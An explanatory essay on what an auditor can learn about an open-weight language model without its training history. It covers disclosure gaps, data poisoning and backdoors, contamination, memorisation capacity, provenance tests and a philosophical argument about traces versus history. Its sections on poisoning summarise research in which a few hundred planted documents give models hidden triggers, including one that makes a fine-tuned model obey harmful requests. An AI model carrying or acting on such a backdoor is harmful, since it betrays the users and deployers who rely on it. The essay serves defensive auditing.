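# Trained weights as the only surviving record when a model's training history is unknown

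## What does an auditor know when a model arrives without its training history?

Many organisations now run AI models that somebody else trained. Often these are open-weight models, meaning that the developer has posted the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures how widely people use such models, uses "open-weight" for any downloadable set of weights, whatever the licence and however little the developer has disclosed.

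An auditor tries to find out whether a model does anything its users would not want, or whether it is as able as its test scores suggest. The auditor usually has to work without the model's training history, meaning the data it learned from, their order, and the procedure that turned them into weights. What the auditor does have determines whether to accept one argument about such cases, which is that general knowledge of how training shapes behaviour is useless and traces inside the model become the practical evidence of what it learned.

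### The contents of the folder

Suppose the auditor downloads a language model from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The folder holds one or more large files of weights. A small configuration file gives the architecture, which is the number of layers, their width and how they connect. Another file lists the tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. The folder usually also includes a licence and a model card, which is a page describing the model. It lacks the training text, the code that filtered that text, the order in which the model saw it, most of the training settings, and the intermediate versions the developer saved during training.

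The auditor can run the model with these files. A language model takes in text as tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below with its own weights and passes on the results, which are called activations. The weights stay the same while the activations change with each input.

Training sets a model's weights. For each stretch of text, the developer's software compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained this way on 33 trillion tokens. The finished file contains no record of which text changed which weights.

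The auditor's model is a fine-tune, meaning that someone trained an existing model, the base model, further, for instance to answer customers in a certain tone. It therefore has two training histories, often from different makers, and the person who uploaded it may know no more about the base model's history than the auditor does. This arrangement is common. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face's download records and found a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models.

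The hidden content that matters most to the auditor is backdoors and contamination. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an otherwise normal model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Attackers can create one by poisoning, which means planting training data meant to give the model a behaviour its developer or user does not want. Developers can also build one in themselves. Contamination, which is usually more innocent, means that the training data included test questions or their answers, so a high score may reflect memory rather than skill.

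American companies are already in the auditor's position. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China jointly investigated how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models, and the two Republican chairs published the investigation in November. Chinese models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so neither has a contractual right to know how the models were made. The chairs also warn that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

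Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found the chairs vague about the actual security risk, since any AI system may contain problems that are hard to detect. This is a fair point, and it means auditors face the same problem with models from other countries. DoorDash's precautions, which include checking model files against cryptographic hashes and permitting only secure file formats, reassured him. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher posted, and a secure format keeps it from running code when an engineer loads it, but neither helps an auditor determine what the model learned.

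### Why the history is missing

An auditor may lack a model's training history for three reasons, which call for different remedies. The developer may never have published the history, may have published an incomplete or false account, or may not know the history either because an outsider secretly added something to the training data.

Many developers disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies against 100 yes-or-no disclosure criteria. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before, though 55 of the criteria were new and some of the old ones had become stricter. Companies scored lowest on training data. Five criteria cover the data's properties: size, languages, subject areas, whether any third party has access, and whether an outsider could rebuild the data. Companies met 15%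 of these on average, and eight of the 13 met none. They met an average of 31% of the criteria on how they acquired the data. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports, which an auditor checking for contamination would ask for. IBM scored 95 overall and met every criterion on data, so disclosure is possible for a commercial developer. Wan and colleagues name copyright lawsuits as one incentive for the other companies not to disclose.

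Developers of open-weight models do not disclose much more. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's criteria to the documents behind 41 model releases, with a cutoff at the end of August 2026. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 criteria on average, and none met more than ten. The other 14 entries came from projects that also publish data and code, and each met at least 14 criteria. Among the open-weight entries, 23 gave the size of the training data, five explained how the developer had acquired the data, two gave the mix of languages, and none gave the mix of subject areas in the detail the criterion requires. Newer releases did not generally disclose more. In 24 pairs of successive releases, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 5, then to 4, then to 3.

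The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a recent example of what an auditor gets to read. It describes a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens as "mathematical contents, codes, web pages, long documents, and other high-quality categories." It also mentions a filter against machine-generated web pages and a preference for scientific papers, and refers to the previous model's data. It doesn't name any sources or give proportions.

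Some developers disclose more about their training data. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) breaks down a Korean model's 19.7 trillion training tokens by language and field, and states that 4.5 trillion of them are synthetic, written by other models. *Motif 3* (2026) traces about 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion tokens to one family of datasets, Nemotron. But Longpre and colleagues calculated that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

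Even the better accounts are incomplete. The Motif team filtered some components of its data further, so an auditor who knows the source still doesn't know which documents were kept. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the training mixture in percentages for each stage, but the developers say these describe the mixture as designed. The first stage stopped after 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion scheduled tokens. These gaps are honest, but some developers may leave out sources deliberately. The House chairs cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Any account of training data that omits such a source is materially wrong, and its reader has no way to notice the omission.

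An auditor cannot reliably check a published training history by training again with the same data and recipe and comparing the weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. Different chips add long columns of numbers in different orders, and over a whole training run the small differences grow into different weights. A mismatch therefore does not show that the developer lied. Existing methods for checking a declared training run give only probabilistic assurance, and the paper points out that they could miss a backdoor, which takes only a few documents to plant.

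Their remedy is to fix the order of every operation, so that anyone can replay any single step of training on an ordinary machine and get the same result to the last bit. They trained a model of 1.61 billion weights this way and released the full dataset, the code and a saved version for every 100 steps. An auditor can check that model's training history, but few other models will come with records like these.

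### When the developer does not know either

Even a fully honest developer could not tell an auditor everything about a model's training data, because developers do not read it. Much of it comes from the public web, which strangers can edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays roughly the same as the model and its dataset grow, at least up to the sizes tested. The usual assumption had been that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text.

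The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power most efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random places. Training each combination three times produced 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The backdoor worked if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger but otherwise wrote normally. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly degraded text.

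The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Nobody has tried this on a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4's. If 250 documents were enough there too, about one token in 76 million would be poisoned.

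Fine-tuning gave the same pattern, which matters when several parties may have fine-tuned a model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned model, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

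The result covers only simple backdoors, such as ones that make a model produce gibberish or switch from English to German. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Most importantly, the team did not test whether poison from the first, large stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. The experiments therefore show that planting a backdoor takes little effort, but not how many released models have one.

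Data poisoning shows why disclosing the training history would not be enough for an auditor. Even if a developer published every training document in order, with a replayable record of each training step, the auditor would still have to find the 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions of others.

### What the auditor can still consult

Three sources of evidence remain. The first is documentation: the model card, the technical report and whatever outsiders have written. These documents are quick to read and sometimes answer a question outright, but for the reasons above, the auditor mostly has to take them on trust.

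The second source is behavioural evidence, which is everything the auditor can learn from the model's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to words it does not choose. Methods that use only inputs and outputs are called black-box methods. Having the weights helps even with these, because the auditor can ask any number of questions and no developer is watching or filtering the replies.

The last source of evidence is the model's internals, meaning its weights and activations. Methods that examine them are called white-box methods. The auditor hopes to find an internal trace, which is a feature of the weights or activations that training left and that carries information about what the model learned. Researchers have built backdoor detectors that work from the model's files alone, with mixed success. Evidence from the internals is not independent of the model's answers, since the same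 weights produce those answers. But the auditor can examine the internals without first guessing the right question to ask.

### Questions about the present and questions about the past

How much any of this evidence can establish depends on whether the question is about the model's present or its past. Whether the model has a backdoor is a question about the present. The weights and the architecture together determine the probabilities it computes for every possible input, so the folder contains the answer, whether or not anyone can extract it. Trying every input is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size DeepSeek-V4 uses, there are about 10<sup>51</sup> possible triggers ten tokens long. A better search method could in principle overcome this difficulty.

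An auditor may be unable to tell from the weights whether a test was in the model's training data. The model may have been trained on a test question once among trillions of tokens and ended up with weights that nobody could tell apart from those it would have had otherwise. In that case, studying the model will not reveal the answer, but a complete and honest list of the training data would, without anyone running the model. The same list would help much less with detecting a backdoor, because the auditor would have to recognise the poisoned data and then still find out whether it had worked.

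Questions about a model's past and questions about its present state can have opposite answers. Souly and colleagues' models trained with 100 poisoned documents had no working backdoor at the end of training. Someone can also install a backdoor by editing the weights directly, even if the model's training data were clean. A company deciding whether to deploy a model mainly needs to know about its present state. A reader who suspects that benchmark scores reflect contamination needs to know what the model was trained on, and the weights may not preserve that information.

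## Why would laws that link training to behaviour be of no use to that auditor?

Psychologists disagreed about whether to predict an animal's behaviour from its past or from its present inner state. B. F. Skinner, the leading advocate of behaviourism, favoured the past. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he described a causal chain with three links: something done to the animal from outside, such as withholding water; an inner condition, such as thirst; and behaviour, such as drinking.

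Skinner advised psychologists to study how drinking depends on the lack of water, without studying thirst. If withholding water reliably causes thirst, and thirst reliably causes drinking, then withholding water reliably causes drinking, and nothing anyone learns about thirst can change that relation. Studying thirst didn't help control behaviour either, because nobody could adjust an animal's nervous system directly, so an experimenter who wanted a thirsty animal had to withhold water or feed it salt. People also usually inferred thirst from the drinking or from the lack of water. Calling an animal thirsty because it drinks doesn't explain the drinking, and calling it thirsty because it has gone a day without water still relies on its history.

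A law of training history is a regularity that links a model's training history to its behaviour without mentioning anything inside the model, much as a rule might link hours without water to the probability of drinking. For example, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents installed a simple backdoor at every model size they tested.

Skinner did not deny that inner states exist. He conceded that independent information about thirst would let an experimenter predict drinking without knowing the animal's past, and that thirst would then be a "preferred type of variable because it would be non-historic". But he said such information was "seldom, if ever, available". By *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), he expected this to change. Once scientists could observe an organism's momentary state, he wrote, they could "use it instead of the history responsible for it in predicting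 behavior". In *About Behaviorism*, he added that a future physiologist's account would be an important advance on his own kind of analysis, which could only relate events separated in time.

Skinner could arrange and record a laboratory animal's history, but he could hardly ever observe its inner condition. The auditor of an open-weight model has no record of its training history, but has its inner condition as a file of weights that can be copied, measured and changed one number at a time. Most of Skinner's reasons for leaving out the inner condition and linking history directly to behaviour therefore don't apply. The remaining difficulty is that a model's weights are an enormous collection of unlabelled numbers, whereas thirst is a single quantity with an obvious relation to drinking.

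### A past that acts without leaving a trace

Skinner left out a link that he believed existed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had earlier considered whether there might be no link at all. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he described mnemic causation, in which a past experience and a present stimulus together cause a response directly, with no lasting change in the brain to connect them. On this view, if the smell of peat smoke reminds someone of an earlier occasion, the causes are the smoke and the earlier occasion. Physiologists had not found memory traces, and Russell wanted to state the laws of memory in terms of things people had observed. He still accepted traces as a working hypothesis and thought mnemic causation no more than possible.

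In mnemic causation, a past event directly causes later behaviour, with no stored trace connecting the two. This is the purest form that a law linking training history to behaviour could take. De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, points out its similarity to the behaviourists' practice of relating a stimulus to a much later response. If language models worked by mnemic causation, an auditor could learn nothing from the weights about what training had taught the model.

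Bernecker (2001), in *Russell on Mnemic Causation*, defends Russell against the usual objection that a cause cannot act after it has ceased to exist. The objection assumes that causes have to do something to bring about their effects, but for Russell causation was only regular sequence, which can have a gap in it. Bernecker's own objection is about storage. A person who witnessed an accident years ago has kept a disposition to recall it ever since, and something must have sustained that disposition. Unless memory works by magic, that something is a continuing process in the person, which is a trace. Bernecker therefore concludes that Russell's theory, once spelled out, turns into the theory it was meant to replace.

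Bernecker also argues that forming a memory and recalling it depend on the past in different ways. What a person stores has to depend on what happened. If a depressed man seems to remember every meeting as unpleasant, Bernecker denies that he remembers the one that really was, because he would believe the same if it had gone well. Recall doesn't have to depend as strictly on what was stored. A man who has taken a drug that makes him accept any suggestion can still remember something unprompted, even though, if prompted, he would have reported it whether or not he had stored it. If experience caused recall directly, the connection would have to be equally strict throughout. With a memory trace in between, it can be strict up to the trace and looser afterwards.

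We can show without a philosophical argument that a language model's past training affects its behaviour through something that exists now. An engineer can copy the file containing a model's weights to a computer that took no part in the training, and the copy will compute the same probabilities as the original, apart from small rounding differences. Whatever training contributed to the model's behaviour must therefore be in the file as a whole, but it does not follow that each thing the model learned left a separate mark that somebody could find.

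### The argument, step by step

The case for relying on traces has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A law of training history needs the training history as its input.
2. The auditor does not have the training history.
3. Training leaves traces inside the model.
4. The auditor can read those traces.
5. So the traces are the practical evidence of what the model learned.

People infer from the first two premises that laws linking training history to behaviour are useless to the auditor, and they use this as an intermediate step in the argument.

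Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) make a recent version of this argument in *Watch the Weights*. Many methods for interpreting a model study its activations on a set of texts, and can find only behaviour that those texts bring out. A backdoor's trigger is unlikely to appear in any text the auditor has, so they study the weights instead. They are criticising research methods, while the numbered argument is about laws, but in both cases a procedure that requires the training data, or similar data, fails when nobody can supply it.

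By definition, a law that links training history to behaviour can't give a prediction without that history. Similarly, a rule based on hours without water gives no prediction until someone supplies the number of hours.

Whether the auditor lacks the training history depends on the model. The history is available for OPEN-1B but largely unavailable for DeepSeek-V4. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) treats its absence as normal, because people who download a model from Hugging Face typically cannot inspect its training data. The study also assumes that they cannot examine the weights and can only query the model. That restriction is odd for someone who has the file, but realistic for a user without the tools or skills to analyse it.

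The premise that training leaves traces is partly conceptual and partly empirical. De Brigard describes a similar division in the study of memory. Philosophers asked whether an account of remembering needs the idea of a trace, while psychologists assumed that traces exist and asked what they were physically and where in the brain to find them. In a neural network, training consists of changing the weights, so any account of training already includes traces. Whether anyone could still distinguish a particular document's effect on the weights at the end of training is an empirical question, and for many documents the answer may be no.

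The argument depends most on the premise that an auditor can read the traces. This premise is entirely empirical, and there is some good evidence for it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Zhong and Raghunathan also report high detection rates, but their main method compares a fine-tune with its base model. An auditor who has the base model already has part of the training history, because the base model is an earlier stage of the fine-tune's training.

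Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the auditor can also run the model and study its answers, which are as available as its weights. To show that traces are *the* practical evidence, and not just some of it, the argument needs the further premise that looking inside the model reveals something that questioning it would not. That premise is also empirical, and it is disputed.

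### What the weights make redundant

Skinner's remark that an observable state could replace history has an exact form. A language model's output depends on its weights and architecture, on the input, and on the sampling settings, which are the rules for picking a token from the probabilities the model has computed. An engineer can set these rules to take the likeliest token every time, or to draw one at random in proportion to its probability. With the architecture fixed,

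P(output | weights, input, settings, history) = P(output | weights, input, settings).

The left side is the probability of an output given everything, including the training history, and the right side is the probability given everything except that history. Because the two are equal, philosophers say that the weights screen off the history from the output. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, apply the same idea to evolution. In the models they study, the recent state of a population screens off its more distant past from its present. This is an assumption in biology that could turn out false, but it holds by construction for a language model, because the program that runs the model has access only to the weights and the input.

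Two training histories that end in identical weights must lead to identical behaviour. This counts against Skinner's claim that information about the inner link can never alter the relation between history and behaviour. Sober's *Methodological Behaviorism, Causal Chains, and Causal Forks* (2017) argues that when two past conditions both act through a single inner state, assuming that state changes what one should predict about how the conditions relate to behaviour. Someone with only a list of histories and the behaviours that followed them would have no reason to expect that different histories can be interchangeable.

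For questions about what the model will do now, screening off settles the matter in favour of the weights only in principle. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) illustrates the limitation with a coin that moves around at random. The coin's earlier positions can help an observer predict where it will go if the observer knows only roughly where it is now, but they are irrelevant if the observer knows its exact position.

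The auditor has the complete weights but has worked out only a few of their consequences, perhaps the model's answers to some thousands of prompts and a handful of statistics about the weights. Learning about the training history can therefore be very informative. Suppose a former employee tells the auditor that a contractor planted documents containing a certain phrase. The auditor then runs the model on that phrase. The weights already determined the response, but the tip identified one input to try among far more possible triggers than anyone could test. Once the auditor has computed the response to that phrase, the tip no longer helps predict it.

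Screening off does not help with questions about the past, even in principle. The equation concerns the step from weights to outputs. To work out a model's history, the auditor has to infer the training from the weights, and several different training histories could have produced the same weights. Sober and Steel make the general point that even where the past completely determines the present, nobody can recover the past from the present unless each possible past leads to a different present.

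Training on different data does not guarantee different weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that two different datasets can, under certain conditions, lead to exactly the same set of possible models, because one batch of examples can sometimes change the weights in the same way as another. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that such coincidences are hard to produce deliberately. Existing methods for finding a substitute batch leave errors that are often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences, so a verifier who has the saved weights from before and after each training step can easily detect them by recomputing the step. An auditor who has only the final weights cannot do this check.

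Information theory gives the auditor a better reason to look inside. The mutual information between two things, written I(X; Y), measures how much, on average, learning one reveals about the other, and it is zero when they are unrelated. Sober and Steel discuss a theorem called the data processing inequality, which applies to any causal chain whose middle link screens off the first from the last. For a model and a fixed list of prompts, it gives

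I(history; outputs) ≤ I(history; weights).

The model's answers therefore cannot contain more information about its training than its weights do. This is only an upper limit, and for a single document both the answers and the weights may contain almost no information. The theorem also does not account for how hard the information is to extract, which may be easy from an answer in plain English and very hard from a table of a trillion numbers.

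### Using a law with part of the history

Laws that link training to behaviour can still be of some use to the auditor, for two reasons. The simpler one is that applying such a law rarely requires the whole training history. An auditor who wants to know whether a model trained on the questions in a certain exam may need only two dates. If the examiners wrote the questions after the developer posted the weights, the model cannot have trained on them. Model cards usually give a date, even when they reveal almost nothing else about training.

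Souly and colleagues' law is useful in the same way. An auditor who knows only that a lot of a model's training data came from the public web can use the law to conclude that the dataset's size doesn't rule out a simple backdoor.

When the auditor is unsure of the history, a law can still yield a prediction. The auditor lists the plausible histories, gives each a probability, and averages the law's predictions:

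P(behaviour) = Σ P(behaviour | history) × P(history).

The prediction will be vague if the list of histories is long and they lead to different behaviour. A company with fifty candidate models may still be able to use it to decide which ones to examine first.

### Running a law backwards

More importantly, a law that predicts behaviour from history can also help an auditor infer history from behaviour. Skinner applied this idea to machines in 1969, remarking that if a machine's responses change according to their consequences, an observer can infer something about the conditions that shaped it from its behaviour.

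Bayes' rule shows how to make the inference. An auditor starts with odds on some claim about the history, for example 1 to 100 that a certain passage was in the training data. After observing the model's behaviour, the auditor multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | passage in training) / P(behaviour | passage not in training).

Both probabilities in the ratio come from a law of training history. Sober and Steel give the example of a system with two states, 0 and 1. If the past state was 0, the present state is 0 with probability 0.96, and if the past state was 1, the present state is 0 with probability 0.02. Observing a 0 now therefore favours a past 0 by 0.96/0.02, or 48 to 1. They mention a convention that treats a ratio of 8 as the start of strong evidence, but warn that even a ratio of 48 does not show that the past state was probably 0, because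 that also depends on how probable a past 0 was before the observation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model given the start of a passage reproduces the rest word for word 30% of the time if the passage appeared 100 times in its training data, and 0.1% of the time if it never appeared. One successful reproduction then multiplies the odds that the passage was in the data by 0.30/0.001, or 300. If the auditor had put those odds at 1 to 100, they become 3 to 1, a 75% chance. A failed attempt multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.999, or about 0.7, which is only weak evidence that the passage was absent, so an auditor would be wrong to treat it as clearing the developer.

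In this example, the auditor learned something substantial about the history without having it and without looking inside the model. The weak point is the 0.1%, because a small change in that figure has a large effect on the result:

| Chance of reproducing a passage never seen | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it was in training, starting from odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 75% |
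| 1% | 30 | 23% |
| 3% | 10 | 9% |
| 10% | 3 | 3% |

An experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) suggests that auditors should not assume the figure is tiny. The researchers took 1,000 sequences that a language model had memorised, removed every verbatim copy from the training data, and trained a new model on what remained. Given the first 25 tokens of each sequence, the new model produced the next 25 exactly for a significant fraction of them. The researchers had chosen sequences that an earlier model could complete, so these were not typical passages, and slightly altered copies may have stayed in the data. But an auditor is also likely to test well-known or formulaic text. The same problem arises with Bernecker's depressed man, whose report that a meeting went badly is worthless as evidence if he would have said so however it went.

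The 30% applies to a passage that the model saw 100 times, but the auditor does not know how many copies the model saw. To judge whether the passage was in the training data at all, the auditor has to average over the possible numbers of copies. Suppose that 90% of the passages in the data appeared once and 10% appeared 100 times, and that the model reproduces a passage it saw once 0.2% of the time. The average reproduction rate is then 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.2%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 300 to about 32.

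Measurements on real models confirm that such details matter. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data, so the researchers could count how often each sentence appeared in that data. The test measured how well a model predicted a sentence, on the theory that it would predict sentences from its training data better than others. A score of 1 would mean that the test separated the two kinds perfectly. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.83 as the number of copies increased. The 0.83 came from comparing twelve famous sentences from the training data with versions that differed by one word. When the researchers compared the same twelve with newly written modern prose instead, the score rose to 0.94. Part of the apparent evidence of training may simply have been the difference between old literary English and modern English.

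An auditor also has to decide what counts as reproducing a passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which a model received the beginning of a well-known sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a probability of about 0.14 of continuing the sentence exactly. The seven most likely continuations, which were the exact one and six slight variations, had a combined probability of about 0.52. A law established for exact copies would mislead an auditor who also counted near-copies.

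Working with these probabilities also keeps the auditor from counting the same evidence twice. If the model reproduces a passage on two attempts, the second success does not justify multiplying the odds by 300 again, because the same weights produced both and the attempts are not independent evidence about the training. For example, "30% of the time" may mean that the model always reproduces three passages in ten and never reproduces the others, in which case the second success was certain after the first and added nothing. The auditor does better to calculate the probability of the continuation once, by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive token, and then ask how often a passage with that history would reach such a value.

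Reading a trace inside the model requires the same kind of reasoning. An unusual pattern in the weights is evidence of poisoning only if poisoned training produces such patterns more often than clean training does. The auditor therefore needs a regularity that connects training with the traces it leaves in the weights, and researchers can establish one only by studying models with known histories. Khilar, for example, could count 14 successes out of 14 only by checking the tokens the method picked out against triggers already on record. Similarly, Skinner wrote that "The Outside Story must be told first" because he thought physiologists would not know what to look for in the nervous system until psychologists had described the behaviour it had to explain.

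## What does training leave in the weights, and what does it erase?

An auditor can read only the traces that remain when training ends. Most documents leave no trace that an auditor could separate from the rest, because training combines the effects of all documents in the same weights. Documents that appear many times or differ sharply from the others are more likely to leave one.

### How training adds documents together

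Training software works through the data in batches. For each text in a batch it calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight, which shows how the model's error on that text would change if the weight rose slightly. It averages the gradients over the batch and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient.

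The learning rate is a small number that sets the step size. The optimiser is the rule for taking steps, and most engineers use a more elaborate one than this.

The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the training steps, and the file contains only the result. If a weight began at 0.010 and ended at 0.013, the change of 0.003 could be the total of a million small increases and decreases, and countless other lists of changes have the same total. Each document's gradient also depended on the weights when it was processed, and so on every document before it, which means no document made a fixed contribution that someone could later subtract.

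A single text has little influence even on the update from its own batch. In a batch of 2,000, it supplies one part in 2,000 of the average gradient, and Suliman and colleagues describe its effect as "drowned out" by the rest. They also found that the effect depends on how badly the model predicts the text. If the prediction is already good, the text's gradient is close to zero and the weights barely change. An ordinary news paragraph late in training has this small effect, in much the same direction as thousands of similar paragraphs. A text full of strange names or codes changes the weights more, and in a direction that few other texts share.

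A passage that appears 100 times in the training data pushes the weights in roughly the same direction 100 times, so the effects add up. This fits the tests on OLMo-2, where sentences from the training data were easier to detect the more often they appeared. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues were both repetitive and unusual. Just 250 were enough, probably because they all taught the same response to the same trigger, and ordinary text, which lacks the trigger, did little to undo what they taught.

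### How much the weights can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) try to measure the total amount of training data that a model can memorise. They define memorisation through compression. If a model gives a token probability p, that token can be recorded in −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. The model has memorised a text to the extent that recording the text takes fewer bits using the model than using only a general knowledge of such texts.

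A model may predict real text well through skill, without having memorised it. For example, a model that can add will complete a sum it has never seen. The researchers therefore trained small models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was one of 2,048 equally likely choices, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. If a trained model can encode a string in 100 bits, it has memorised the other 604 bits.

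The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total they memorised levelled off at a value roughly proportional to model size, about 3.6 bits per weight. A line fitted through the results gives 3.64, while the average over all the model shapes is 3.51 for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights. Doubling the storage per weight added only about 9% to what the models could memorise.

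Other experiments give lower numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 in models that memorised random labels. How much a weight can hold evidently depends on what the model has to store and how it trains. The 3.6 also comes from models with at most 20 million weights, so applying it to a commercial model means extrapolating a long way.

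These differences hardly matter to an auditor. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the size of one of Meta's Llama 3 models. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They put the training text at around 7 terabytes, which looks too low, because 15 trillion tokens of about four characters each come to some 60 terabytes. Spread evenly across the training tokens, the model's capacity would be 0.002 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens. The estimates of 2 and 0.78 bits per weight would reduce the total capacity to 2 and 0.8 gigabytes.

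Text is compressible, so the comparison with 60 terabytes exaggerates the gap. If each token takes only 2 bits once a good language model has removed everything predictable, the training set would still need 30 trillion bits, about a thousand times the 28.8 billion bits the model could hold. At 2 bits per token, though, that capacity would be enough for 144,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. A model of this size could therefore have memorised many particular texts, even though the typical document in its training data left almost nothing specific behind.

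Morris and colleagues saw this happen when they repeated the experiment with web pages, after removing duplicates. Models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data than that, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting text in general. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. The likelihood ratio had fallen to about 1, so a successful completion was no longer evidence that a passage had been in the training data. The team's calculations also imply that a standard test of membership inference (deciding whether a given item was in the training data) should fail for the average passage in most current models.

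### Traces of order

Later training steps partly overwrite earlier ones, so a model tends to predict recently seen text slightly better than text from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to test whether one model descends from another. The method is named after the palimpsest, a parchment scraped and written over.

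The test requires the order of the training examples used for the original developer's model. The researchers gave some of these examples to the suspect model, recorded the probability it assigned to each, and calculated the correlation between those probabilities and the training order. Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so a model with no connection to that training run should not systematically assign higher probabilities to later examples, whatever they contain. Statisticians can therefore calculate exactly how likely a given correlation is to arise by chance.

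The team applied the test to more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with published training data. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most once in 100 million times. As a check, they took two Pythia models of the same size, trained separately on nearly the same text, and compared both with the first model's training order. The first showed a clear correlation and the second almost none. The training order also leaves traces in the text a model writes. The researchers could recognise a descendant from a few hundred tokens of its output by retraining the last part of the original run on reshuffled data for comparison.

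This is good evidence that the order of the training data leaves a trace and that the trace survives fine-tuning. The trace is faint, though. The probabilities of single examples are so noisy that the trend appears only over a large number of them, so nobody could use it to date one document. The test also cannot reveal an unknown order, because it compares the model with an order that the tester already has. An auditor could use it to check whether a fine-tune of unclear origin comes from OLMo, but not to learn anything about the order of DeepSeek-V4's data. The test detects a trace in the weights, but it is a black-box method because it needs only the model's probabilities.

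### Trying to get the data back

For small networks that sort pictures into two classes, researchers have recovered recognisable training images from the weights alone. When such a network has trained for long enough, its weights settle into a known form:

weights = λ<sub>1</sub>g<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>g<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>n</sub>g<sub>n</sub>.

Each g is the gradient for one training image, and each λ measures how much that image counts. Only the images closest to the boundary between the two classes have a nonzero λ. The attacker knows the left side and searches for images that make the right side match it.

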